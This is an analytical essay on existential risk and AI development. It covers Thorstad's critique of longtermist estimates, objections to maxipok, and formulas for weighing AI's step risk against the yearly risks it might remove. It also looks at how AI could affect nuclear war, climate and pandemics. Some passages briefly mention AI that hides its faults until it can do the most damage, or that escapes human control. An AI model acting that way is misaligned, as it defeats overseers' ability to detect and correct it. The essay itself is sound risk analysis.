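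(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, this comes to four centuries. Halving this century's risk, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before, raises the future's value to 4.5 centuries, a gain of half a century. If r is 2%, the future is worth 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk also adds half a century. Removing this century's risk altogether adds exactly one century, whatever r is. Riley Harris's summary of the paper explains that when risk is high, humanity probably won't last long anyway, and when risk is low, there is little of it to remove.

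| Risk per century | Value of the future, in centuries | Value after halving this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2% forever | 49 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% now, 0.01% in every later century | 8,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

With a constant existential risk of 20% per century, a cut of one percentage point this century is worth five years of civilization, compared with Bostrom's ten million. His figure requires the risk in each later century to be about one in ten million. Thorstad calls the belief that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level the "time of perils" hypothesis. The fall has to come soon because, at 20% per century, humanity would have only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty centuries.

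Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds them all weak. Humanity might become wise enough to handle its power, but nobody has made a precise argument that it will. Thorstad considers the second reason the best of the three: richer societies might spend more on safety, as the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in an economic model. But in that model the risk grows with consumption, whereas the worst risks probably come from new technology, and spending might not be enough to contain them. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid but probably not from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

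*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that even a constant risk might be much lower than he assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which is nearly 10% a century, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 10% and 1% a century equally credible should average the values of the two futures, 9 and 99 centuries, to get 54 centuries. A future with a constant risk of about 1.8% a century has that value, and 1.8% is much closer to 1% than to 10%.

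The other reply concerns AI, which many people consider the main reason to expect a time of perils. If a superintelligence with good goals could suppress every other danger indefinitely, risk might fall as far as Bostrom's argument needs. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, another reply, notes that Thorstad's paper sets aside the effects of AI. In an earlier essay, Thorstad claims only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak (Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*). One of his defenders thinks a benevolent, all-powerful AI is itself far from proven.

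This is a problem for people who use the size of the future to argue against AI. If they believe humanity is in a time of perils that AI will end, a long delay in developing AI prolongs it. If they expect risk to stay high whatever AI does, Thorstad's calculation applies, and reducing this century's risk is one important aim among several.

### Contested values and dangerous remedies

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the values built into the definition of existential risk. They trace most research in the field to a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three ideas: the belief that enhanced successors to humans could live far better lives than ours, the utilitarian aim of maximising total wellbeing, and the view that people should often choose whatever is best for the very distant future. Bostrom's definition counts a nuclear war that kills everyone as an existential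 catastrophe, but also a billion years in which people live sustainably and as equals without ever developing much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would group these two futures together, and they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured judging actions by their consequences.

Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the harm that governments could do in trying to prevent extinction. The nuclear threat led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to build a large system of official secrecy. A study of natural disasters found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Bostrom has discussed requiring everyone to wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that officials monitor, to stop individuals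 from using some future technology to destroy civilization. Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring autocrat could use such proposals as an excuse.

A defender of Bostrom's maxipok rule can accept much of this. A permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe too, so anyone applying the rule properly has to count the chance that worldwide surveillance would create one. The objection about contested values is also weaker when applied only to extinction, which Cremer and Kemp agree most people would want to avoid. They also acknowledge that the share of philosophers who hold a view doesn't show whether it is true.

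Cremer and Kemp's objection still succeeds against using maxipok by itself. A temporary tyranny that jailed a million people would count for nothing under maxipok if humanity recovered, so counting response risk more carefully wouldn't protect those people. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge which risks are worth taking, and think such a group would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of a utopia. Future people can't attend an assembly any more than they can vote, which is a gap in the proposal. But the assemblies are meant to constrain experts who might otherwise act on a single number, and they don't need to represent everyone who will ever live to do that.

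### Better and worse ways to survive

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) accept that the distant future matters enormously but reject maxipok. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk but entrench authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 100 provided extinction is avoided, its expected value is 99. With the government, the expected value is 95. Maxipok still favours the government, because under that rule only the 1% extinction risk matters.

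They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. For the world government, the first term is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. People who follow maxipok ignore the second term.

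Bostrom ignores a 5% loss in the future's value because he thinks the likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, and that sufficiently good civilizations may gradually approach the best possible course. The loss would then correct itself in time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Rival groups might also divide up the galaxies, with some using their share well and others badly, so the future's value could fall anywhere between very good and very bad.

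Advanced AI could make some arrangements permanent without causing a catastrophe. A digital enforcer could copy itself, store backups and check each copy against the original, so a constitution it upheld might never change. This weakens the sceptic's objection that the effects of everything short of a catastrophe fade over millions of years, as those of most ancient wars have. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper by its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, estimates that such permanent arrangements are at least as likely as extinction this century. It recommends attention to any event that could shift the expected value of the future by 0.1%.

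Nobody can measure whether a world government would make the future 5% worse or 0.5% worse. At 0.5%, maxipok gives the right answer in the example. But the objection holds as long as such losses are possible, because maxipok excludes them by the definition of existential catastrophe. If a catastrophe means losing at least half of the future's value, as it may in Greaves's version, a permanent loss of 40% doesn't count. Who controls the first superintelligence may matter greatly even if everyone survives. The cancer cure still matters as little as before on this view, since MacAskill and Assadi add only lasting effects.

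### Staking everything

Häggström (2025) reports in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and sets his own at 2%. If the risk is below that, Aaronson doesn't consider it a good enough reason to halt AI, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save it.

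Aaronson also warns that excessive caution has done great harm before. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were protecting the world. He argues that by making reactors slow and expensive to build, they increased fossil fuel use and helped cause today's climate crisis.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees about nuclear power but doesn't think it settles the matter for AI. He argues that a faulty reactor fails in a limited way, while a faulty AI might hide its faults until it could do the most damage. His main argument is an analogy with gambling. Suppose a player with $1,000 can bet on coin flips at double or nothing, and guesses right 75% of the time. Each dollar she bets returns $1.50 on average. If she bets everything on each of five flips, she ends up with about $7,600 on average, but has a 76% chance of ending up with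 nothing. The average is high only because she ends up very rich in the few cases where she wins all five.

Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake, she should bet half her money on each flip. If she then wins 38 of 50 flips, about the number she should expect, her $1,000 becomes $1.2 million. If she had bet everything each time, a single loss would have left her with nothing. Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society should take nearly all of them because it can recover from the failures. But developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. If society tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, some people die in accidents and the rest live in abundance. If it tries ten technologies like AI with the same odds, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024.

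The analogy breaks down because the gambler can keep half her money safe, while humanity has no safe option if pandemics and nuclear war could also destroy it. Declining AI then stakes everything too, at different odds. Alexander partly accepts this when he calls a world that never tries AI, and dies of something else in a century or two, "pretty depressing". "Never stake everything" therefore can't be an absolute rule. It can still serve as advice to choose the path with the lowest chance of ruin, which depends on AI's net effect on existential risk. Aaronson's 2% is also a smaller concession than it sounds, because if AI reduced other existential risks by more than two percentage points, he could accept it without giving its other benefits any weight.

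Häggström, a mathematician, is much less willing to take the gamble. In his opening example, a taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks an AI company has even more reason for restraint, because it risks eight billion lives, doesn't know the odds and hasn't asked permission. The unknown odds and the lack of permission count against the company, but the larger stakes are less decisive because the benefits are larger too. A fairer comparison would be a taxi carrying a dying patient to hospital, where some passengers would want to know the exact odds before deciding.

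He declines to state his own Faust parameter, but places the limit far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Even a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, though he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by huge losses. He wants developers to prove that the risk is small before they release a system. He used to find longtermism more useful, but now regards arguments about people a million years away as an "impractical detour" when readers and their families might die within a few years.

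Häggström also warns against applying a limit to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The risks are probably not independent, since one harmless model is some evidence that the next will be harmless too, but a limit still has to cover the whole course of development.

He argues that informed consent in the medical sense would require giving every person a veto over technologies that affect them, which would prevent anyone from building anything large. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which the danger from AI is a central issue and voters understand it.

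### Between one number and ordinary weighing

After these objections, existential risk still carries great weight in decisions about AI, but other considerations count too. A government could, for example, set a ceiling on how much an AI programme may raise total existential risk, refuse any programme that exceeds it, and weigh the costs and benefits of the rest in the usual way. The table compares this rule with maxipok and with ordinary cost-benefit analysis measured in present lives. It assumes a ceiling of 0.1 percentage points, a population of 8 billion, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction.

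| Invented AI programme | Maxipok | Present lives only | Ceiling, then present lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 30 million lives, adds 0.3 points of risk | Refuse | Accept (+6 million) | Refuse |
| Saves 30 million lives, adds 0.05 points | Refuse | Accept (+26 million) | Accept |
| Costs 10 million lives, removes 0.05 points | Accept | Refuse (−6 million) | Refuse |

Below the ceiling, extinction still counts as 8 billion deaths, so a trivial benefit can't justify adding 0.09 percentage points of risk. The rule is awkward just above the ceiling, where it rejects a programme that would save a billion lives for exceeding the limit by a hundredth of a percentage point. Somebody also has to choose the ceiling, and that choice involves an unstated judgement about how much future people matter.

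Reporting both balances makes that judgement visible. For the first programme in the table, an analyst would report only that it saves 30 million lives and adds 0.3 points of existential risk. The programme breaks even if avoiding one point of risk is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only people now alive would value a point at 80 million lives and accept the programme. Someone who also gives future generations a quarter as much weight as the present population would break even, and anyone who gives them more would refuse. If the programme could also permanently change who holds power, the analyst should add a third line for that, as MacAskill and Assadi's division suggests.

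Advice on AI is more useful when it presents both the net effect on existential risk and the overall balance of costs and benefits. But these two balances don't give a regulator a rule for approving or refusing a company's request. She also needs a ceiling on acceptable risk, and the citizens' assemblies that Cremer and Kemp propose would be a reasonable place to set it.

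## How would the net effect be calculated?

A limit on how much an AI programme may add to existential risk is useful only if someone can calculate how much it adds. The simplest calculation needs four numbers: the one-off risk of the transition to advanced AI, the yearly risk from everything else without AI, the same yearly risk with AI, and the number of years to count. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from counting a danger under the wrong number or changing what a number means partway through.

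### State risk and step risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a given condition. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk comes once, when humanity moves from one condition to another. Building the first superintelligence is the usual example. Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*.

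Humanity has a reason to leave a risky state quickly, because every extra year adds danger. A step risk doesn't create the same presumption in favor of speed, because the danger depends on how well people take the step. Whether they should hurry or wait therefore depends on what they would do with the extra time.

Natural hazards are mostly state risks, and dangers from new technology are mostly step risks. Nuclear war is an exception, because it comes from technology but its risk accumulates for as long as the weapons exist.

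### The formula

The four numbers are:

- a, the probability that the transition to advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe
- h, the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from everything else, without advanced AI
- h′, that yearly probability with advanced AI
- T, the horizon, or number of years to count

Without AI, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. For small h this is almost exactly exp(−hT), so

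risk without AI = 1 − exp(−hT)

With AI, humanity has to survive the transition and then T years at the new yearly risk:

risk with AI = 1 − (1 − a) × exp(−h′T)

The net effect is the second risk minus the first. AI lowers the total only if

a < 1 − exp(−(h − h′)T)

The right-hand side is a threshold that depends on how much yearly risk AI removes and for how long. If AI removes none, any risk from the transition increases total existential risk.

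In an invented case, a is 10%, h is 0.1% and h′ is 0.02%, so AI removes four-fifths of the other risk.

| Horizon | Total risk without AI | Total risk with AI | Highest a at which AI lowers the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.0% | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 500 years | 39.3% | 18.6% | 33.0% |
| 1,000 years | 63.2% | 26.3% | 55.1% |

AI raises the total risk over a century but more than halves it over five centuries, and the change from increase to decrease comes at about 132 years. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether it lowers existential risk, because one means this century and the other the next five. Most of the debate is about a century or less, which makes AI look worse because that period includes all of the step risk but excludes most of the protection. If h is 0.1%, even an AI that eliminated every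 other danger would lower the century's total only if its step risk were below 9.5%.

In this example the gap in AI's favour is widest after about 2,100 years and then shrinks, because any constant yearly risk, however small, makes a catastrophe practically certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough for its sum over all future years to be finite. An AI that leaves the yearly risk at 0.02% therefore only postpones the catastrophe, from about 1,000 years away on average to about 5,000 if the transition goes well.

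### Whether to wait

So far the comparison is between building advanced AI now and never building it, which few people propose. Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

Suppose the transition comes after s years. Humanity then has to survive s years without AI's protection, the transition itself, and the remaining years with protection:

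chance of survival = exp(−hs) × (1 − a) × exp(−h′(T − s))

Another year of waiting means one more year at h instead of h′, and one more year of safety research to lower a. The wait lowers total risk only if

yearly cut in a > (1 − a) × (h − h′)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.08%, or 0.072 percentage points. Humanity should therefore wait if another year of research would cut AI's risk from 10% to 9.9%, but waiting makes things worse if the risk would fall only to 9.95%.

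The horizon T doesn't appear in this condition. It determines whether AI is better than no AI, but it doesn't affect whether to wait another year, as long as it is longer than the wait. Being convinced that AI will save humanity over five centuries is therefore not a reason to want it this year.

Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. The first year's cut is one percentage point, about fourteen times what the condition requires. The cuts shrink each year and stop being worth the wait after about 24 years, when AI's risk has fallen to 0.8%.

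| Horizon | Never build AI | Build it now | Build it after 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.5% | 11.8% | 4.6% |
| 500 years | 39.3% | 18.6% | 11.9% |

Over a century, AI now is worse than no AI, and AI in 24 years is better than either.

These waits are longer than the ones in Bostrom's calculation for people now alive. In his model, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts AI's risk by about 2.5% of the chance of success. Here the threshold is only 0.08% of that chance, because ordinary deaths don't count. Bostrom left the matching analysis for existential risk to later work, which he warned might never get done.

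Whoever controls the launch may also use a different h. If a government cares only about its own survival, sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed, and thinks AI would end that danger, it should launch once AI's risk falls to about 9%. In this example, the best time to launch for humanity as a whole is when the risk falls to 0.8%.

### McAleese on timelines

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) reasons this way about when superintelligence should arrive. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is well above Ord's 10% for the century, which allows for a lot of future safety work, and below the 90% or more that McAleese thinks possible if nobody had done any safety work. He also guesses that each year of research on aligning AI with human goals removes about one percentage point,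 which would bring the risk to roughly zero in fifty years. He expects the easy discoveries to run out, but supposes that this will be roughly offset by more researchers joining and by their experiments becoming more relevant as AI systems come to resemble superintelligence.

He compares that one point a year with the risks that humanity runs by waiting. He adds up Ord's figures for the state risks from natural hazards, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and gets about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than the gain from a year of research. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years for AI without accumulating much risk. Bostrom made a similar judgement in *Superintelligence*, and it was a large part of why he doubted that faster progress in computer hardware was desirable, according to the reading-group notes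 *Superintelligence 27*.

Step risks from other technologies are much larger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and two broader groups of dangers from human activity add up to about 8% over the century. McAleese compares this total with Ord's 10% for AI and concludes that delaying AI tends to help if its risk is larger, while an earlier AI might be safer if the other risks are larger or growing.

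That comparison doesn't settle whether to delay, because the delay condition depends almost entirely on how fast AI's risk falls, not on how large it is. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.09 percentage points a year. If AI's risk is 50%, it has to fall by only about 0.045 points a year to meet the condition, and McAleese expects it to fall by a full point. On his own numbers, the case for waiting is far stronger than he claims.

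But the numbers could be wrong in ways that weaken the case for waiting. For example, step risks don't arrive evenly. Suppose a technology for making new pathogens will appear in 2040 with a one-off 5% risk, which a well-behaved superintelligence would prevent if it already existed. The risk from launching AI is 30% in 2039 and falls by a point a year. Launching in 2039 gives a 70% chance of survival. Launching in 2041 gives 95% of 72%, or 68.4%, so waiting those two years lowers the chance of survival. Once 2040 has passed, waiting helps again.

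This is why Yudkowsky wants Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology. McAleese objects that developing AI sooner also leaves less time to make it safe. He prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This would change the order in which technologies arrive without rushing AI, but it needs a great deal of cooperation between countries.

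The straight line from 50% to zero is also hard to believe, since the last percentage point would probably take far more work to remove than the first. If research instead removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, the first year's cut is still one percentage point, but later cuts are smaller. With the other yearly risk at 0.09%, the best time to launch is then in about 120 years, when the launch risk would be 4%.

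Of the three further complications McAleese considers, the most awkward for supporters of delay is a hardware overhang, in which cheap, powerful computers accumulate while AI development waits. Once small groups can afford to build a superintelligence, more of them will race, some won't be able to pay for a safety team, and they will be harder to inspect. Bostrom adds that when a pause ends, the accumulated computing power could produce a sudden jump in AI, in a world that has had no practice living with weaker systems. The delay condition therefore depends on the net change in a. If a year of research lowers a by 1 point but a year of cheaper hardware raises it by 0.95, the net cut of 0.05 points is less than the 0.072 that the invented example requires.

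War between great powers could also raise AI's risk, by ending cooperation and making each side hurry. McAleese gives no figure for this effect. If such a war had a 0.25% chance of starting in any year and would add ten points to a, waiting another year would add 0.025 points to a on average. That increase counts against waiting, but it is small compared with the gains he expects from research.

The last complication favours delay. Genetic engineering might eventually produce people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, who would speed up both AI development and the work of making AI safe. McAleese suspects safety would gain more, because trial and error may be enough to build a superintelligence, while making it safe on the first attempt takes foresight. He admits that such people would probably come too late if AI progress is fast.

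### Three traps

An AI-assisted pandemic can easily be counted twice. Suppose that in the example, two of the ten points in *a* come from people who use AI to make a pathogen, and that *h′*, which adds up to about 2% over a century, consists of the same pandemics. If the analyst removes them from *a*, the century's total with AI falls from 11.8% to 9.8%, and AI's net effect shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.3. She can avoid the double counting by defining *a* narrowly, for instance as catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control during the transition, and putting every misuse of AI under *h′*.

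Adding risks together is another source of error, because humanity can go extinct only once. In the example, the century's risks with AI are 10% and 2%. Adding them gives 12%, while the formula gives 11.8%, since a later danger matters only if humanity survived the transition. The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. They probably aren't, because the same war or the same careless governments would make both worse. If a quarter of possible futures contain a great-power war, and both risks are five times as high in those futures as in peaceful ones, the total is about 11.7%. These differences are too small to matter here, but they can be large when the risks are large. If two risks of 50% always strike together, the total is 50%, whereas the formula would give 75% and adding them would give 100%.

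The risks in different years aren't independent either if h is unknown. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18%. The average is still 0.1%, but the risk without AI over 500 years is 34%, rather than the 39% that a known h of 0.1% would give, because a world that has survived for a few centuries is probably one of the safer ones.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that because risks overlap, the greater the danger from biotechnology, the less extra danger superintelligence can bring. Advances in computing that made biological weapons easier to build could therefore reduce the threat from superintelligence. The arithmetic is right. If pandemics already carried a 90% risk, an AI with a 10% risk would raise the total by only one point, to 91%. But this doesn't make anyone safer, because computing advances that increase the danger from pandemics raise the total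 risk, and if AI is responsible for those advances, they count against AI. A world in so much danger also has more to gain from a protective AI. An AI that brought the same 10% risk but halved the danger from pandemics would cut the total from 90% to about 50%.

The most damaging mistake in these arguments is changing the baseline midway. In the example, AI cuts the century's other risks from 9.5% to 2%, a reduction of 7.5 points compared with never building it. Launching AI now rather than a year later adds only one point of risk from AI itself, if research removes a tenth of that risk each year. An enthusiast who weighs the 7.5 points against the one point will conclude that AI is very safe, but no two scenarios differ by both amounts. A critic can make the opposite mistake by counting AI's full 10% risk but only the two points of protection that a 24-year delay would lose.

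McAleese comes close to this mistake by using both the 50% risk for a superintelligence built in 2022 and Ord's 10% risk for the century. On his straight line, the risk falls to 10% only in about 2062, but one of the forecasts he cites gave even odds of human-level AI by 2041. Ord also estimated his figures for other dangers for the century he expects, in which AI may well arrive, so his figure for engineered pandemics is a mixture of h and h′.

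### What the simple model leaves out

The yearly risks don't have to be constant. If they vary, AI lowers the total when

sum of (h − h′) over all the years counted > −ln(1 − a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 10% step risk gives 0.105 on the right-hand side. In the example, protection contributes 0.0008 a year, so it takes 132 years to make up for the step. Adding one complication at a time changes the answer as follows:

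| Change to the invented example | Total risk with AI over 100 years | Horizon beyond which AI lowers the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 132 years |
| AI itself adds 0.05% a year after the transition | 16.1% | 351 years |
| Other risks are 0.5% a year for the first ten years | 15.9% | 192 years |
| The transition takes 30 years | 12.8% | 147 years |
| Other risks halve every 50 years, with or without AI | 11.0% | None |

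The second row matters most, because treating AI purely as a step risk assumes that the danger ends once the transition has gone well. McAleese assumes this by definition, since an aligned superintelligence would pose no danger itself and could remove all other dangers. But people might keep building new systems, any of which could fail, or lose control of an old one. *The AI Dilemma*, a summary of Jones's growth model, describes the opposite assumption, that the risk recurs every year while the AI is switched on. In the example, if AI's own yearly risk reaches 0.08%, it cancels all the protection AI provides, and AI raises total risk at every horizon.

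The ten dangerous years in the third row represent a rush of inventions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine the past century's discoveries, including the atomic bomb and biological weapons, compressed into a decade. AI that did the work of human researchers could cause a similar rush. Without AI, the world might still make most of the same inventions, only later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if each invention carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, bringing it forward leaves the total long-run risk unchanged. In that case, the rush adds to AI's net risk over a century but makes little difference over a thousand years, unless having the inventions arrive together is itself more dangerous.

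Bostrom thinks the transition may be a series of small advances and deployments, with no single launch day. If it is spread over thirty years, the overall step risk stays at 10%, and the protection grows steadily, the slower start adds about one percentage point to the risk over a century, the smallest increase in the table. The 10% might change, though. It would fall if people learned from early failures and stopped in time. But Bostrom also warns that AI systems just short of full capability could spread bioweapons, fill the sky with autonomous drones or trigger a major war. Each year spent at that stage would add danger, so the transition would behave more like a state risk, which is a reason to get through it quickly.

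In the last row, the other risks halve every fifty years even without AI. That could happen if richer societies spend more on safety, as they do in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If AI removes four-fifths of the remaining risk, its protection never offsets a step risk above about 5.6%.

The same model also supports faster progress, because a society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous stage. In one of the paper's examples, the yearly risk is 0.1% and the economy grows by 2% a year. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%, even though it can make the next few years more dangerous. The result requires that all technology advance together and that the government respond well, so it doesn't carry over to speeding up AI alone. When the danger comes from developing a technology, the paper finds that faster progress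 can raise or lower the total risk.

Stopping all technology isn't safe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of the paper, argue that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. The danger of a halt depends on what makes up h. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant expected the yearly risk to drop almost to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. As a rough check using McAleese's figures, a world that keeps inventing everything except AI has an h of about 0.09%, while a world that stops inventing keeps only the state risks, about 0.003%. If AI carried a 10% step risk and then removed every other danger, it would lower total risk after about 120 years compared with the first world, and after about 3,500 years compared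 with the second.

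## What could AI do to each existential risk?

The yearly risk *h* combines very different dangers. AI could reduce some and worsen others, and a few are so small that removing them would hardly change the total. The natural hazards that people often mention first matter least when judged by a threshold of 0.1 percentage points over the century.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

According to *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, NASA already uses machine learning to detect dangerous asteroids and predict their paths, and AI could help engineers choose a way to deflect one. But humanity's long survival suggests that a fatal impact this century is very unlikely with or without AI. Deflection technology could also be dangerous, since a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push another one towards it.

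The essay also reports that NASA scientists consider supervolcanoes a greater risk than asteroids. About 20 are known, and Yellowstone erupts every 600,000 to 800,000 years. If the others erupt about as often, there is a supervolcanic eruption roughly every 35,000 years, or a 0.3% chance of one per century. Humans would then have lived through eight or nine of them. If each had carried a 30% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 5%. Supervolcanoes therefore probably pose an existential risk of less than 0.1% per century, and AI could remove only part of it.

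AI might still help with volcanic eruptions. The world has only about 2,000 volcanologists, and AI could help them find warning signs in rocks and ice cores. A 2018 report identified 64 possible interventions, and one possibility is to cool the magma by using its heat to generate electricity. Cheap food that grows without sunlight might be worth more than any of these, because it would help survivors of an eruption, an asteroid strike or a nuclear war. If AI makes such food possible, an assessment should count the benefit across all three hazards.

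### Climate change

AI could cut emissions by improving batteries, solar panels and electricity networks. The same essay mentions that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used AI in 2016 to cut the cost of cooling data centres by 40%. But AI itself consumes electricity, and a faster-growing economy would use more energy, so AI could raise or lower emissions overall. The essay doesn't compare these effects with the savings.

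The effect on existential risk is small in any case. Ord's figures for natural hazards, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.3% for the century. Nuclear war makes up 0.1 percentage points of that, which leaves at most 0.2 for climate change. AI would have to remove at least half of the climate risk to pass the threshold, and much of the warming it could prevent depends on how much fossil fuel people burn in the next few decades. Failed harvests and mass migration might also contribute to a war, but that effect belongs under nuclear war.

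### Nuclear war

AI could make nuclear war less likely by helping governments monitor one another and negotiate. Image recognition could find signs that a country is moving its weapons, and diplomats could use AI to search for compromises. *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* supports the idea that AI could help diplomats by citing a system Meta built in 2022, which played the board game Diplomacy better than humans by negotiating with them in words. This is weak evidence that AI would promote peace, because players win Diplomacy by coming out ahead of the others, often through deception. A government that used the same skill to bluff could end up in a war.

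Better surveillance also has dangers. A country that could find every enemy missile and submarine might hope to destroy them all in a first strike, and an enemy who feared this would have a reason to launch early. Governments might also give machines more control over when to fire. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Hacking could cause a false alarm, too. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its safety framework. None of this shows whether AI raises or lowers the chance of war, or by how much.

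Some supporters of rapid AI development think that it offers the only lasting way out of the nuclear danger. They argue as follows:

1. If the yearly chance of nuclear war never falls towards zero, a war will eventually happen.
2. Human institutions can't be relied on to bring it down. After the Cold War, trade and shared leadership seemed to be making the great powers safer, but since the mid-2010s Russia and China have moved back towards rule by one man.
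3. A superhuman AI with no national loyalties could design political settlements that human leaders can't.
4. So humanity should build one as soon as possible, even at some risk.

If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.5%, the chance of one within thirty years is about 14%. But the third step assumes that the AI has no agenda of its own and that governments would trust an AI built by a rival. According to the argument, countries that follow the AI's advice would also gain a decisive advantage. Their enemies might foresee this and attack first, so the attempt to escape nuclear war could cause one.

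The same people sometimes cite the lack of any sign of alien civilizations in the galaxy as evidence that nuclear war destroys them more often than AI does. They argue that nobody would hear from a civilization that died in a nuclear war, whereas an AI that killed its makers would survive and spread, and humans might expect to see it. However, machines expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as anyone could see them, so the sky would look empty until then. It would also look empty if life were rare.

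People who regard AI as the main danger reply more directly that it is hard to kill every human without specifically trying to, so nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics are at most global catastrophes. On this view, an AI that ended these dangers would save a great many lives but remove very little existential risk. Ord's estimate of 0.1% for nuclear war supports this view. An AI that abolished nuclear war would lower the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points, and a 0.1% risk from the AI itself would cancel the gain.

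Defenders of the nuclear argument answer that the survivors would live under military regimes that kept fighting. In one version, a major nuclear war happens every 150 years and recovery takes 1,000 years, so civilization never recovers. Both numbers can be right only if survivors can rebuild nuclear arsenals much faster than everything else, which is doubtful because nuclear weapons need advanced industry.

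Their other answer is better. If militarised survivors eventually built AI, they would probably build it as a weapon. Suppose a full-scale war would add ten percentage points to the danger from a later AI. With Ord's 5% chance of such a war, this adds 0.5 percentage points to existential risk, five times his figure for nuclear war itself. This supports building AI before a war rather than after one, but it gives no reason to prefer building AI to never building it, because a world that never builds AI faces no danger from it.

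### Pandemics

Humanity has survived natural pandemics, like asteroids, for hundreds of thousands of years, so using AI to spot outbreaks early would do little to change existential risk. It could still save millions of lives. One study found, for example, that Amazon reviews complaining about "loss of smell" tracked the spread of Covid-19.

Engineered pandemics are different because somebody could design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible. People who say that only AI threatens extinction usually accept this exception. But they add that companies invest enormous sums in AI, while nobody is known to spend anything similar on a virus to end humanity. That comparison is less reassuring if AI makes such a virus cheaper to develop. If Ord is right that engineered pandemics pose a 3% existential risk this century, AI would pass the threshold by changing that risk by as little as a thirtieth.

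On the protective side, AI could speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, detect new pathogens and help investigators trace an attack to its source. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins, which helps researchers design drugs. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from AI companies. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

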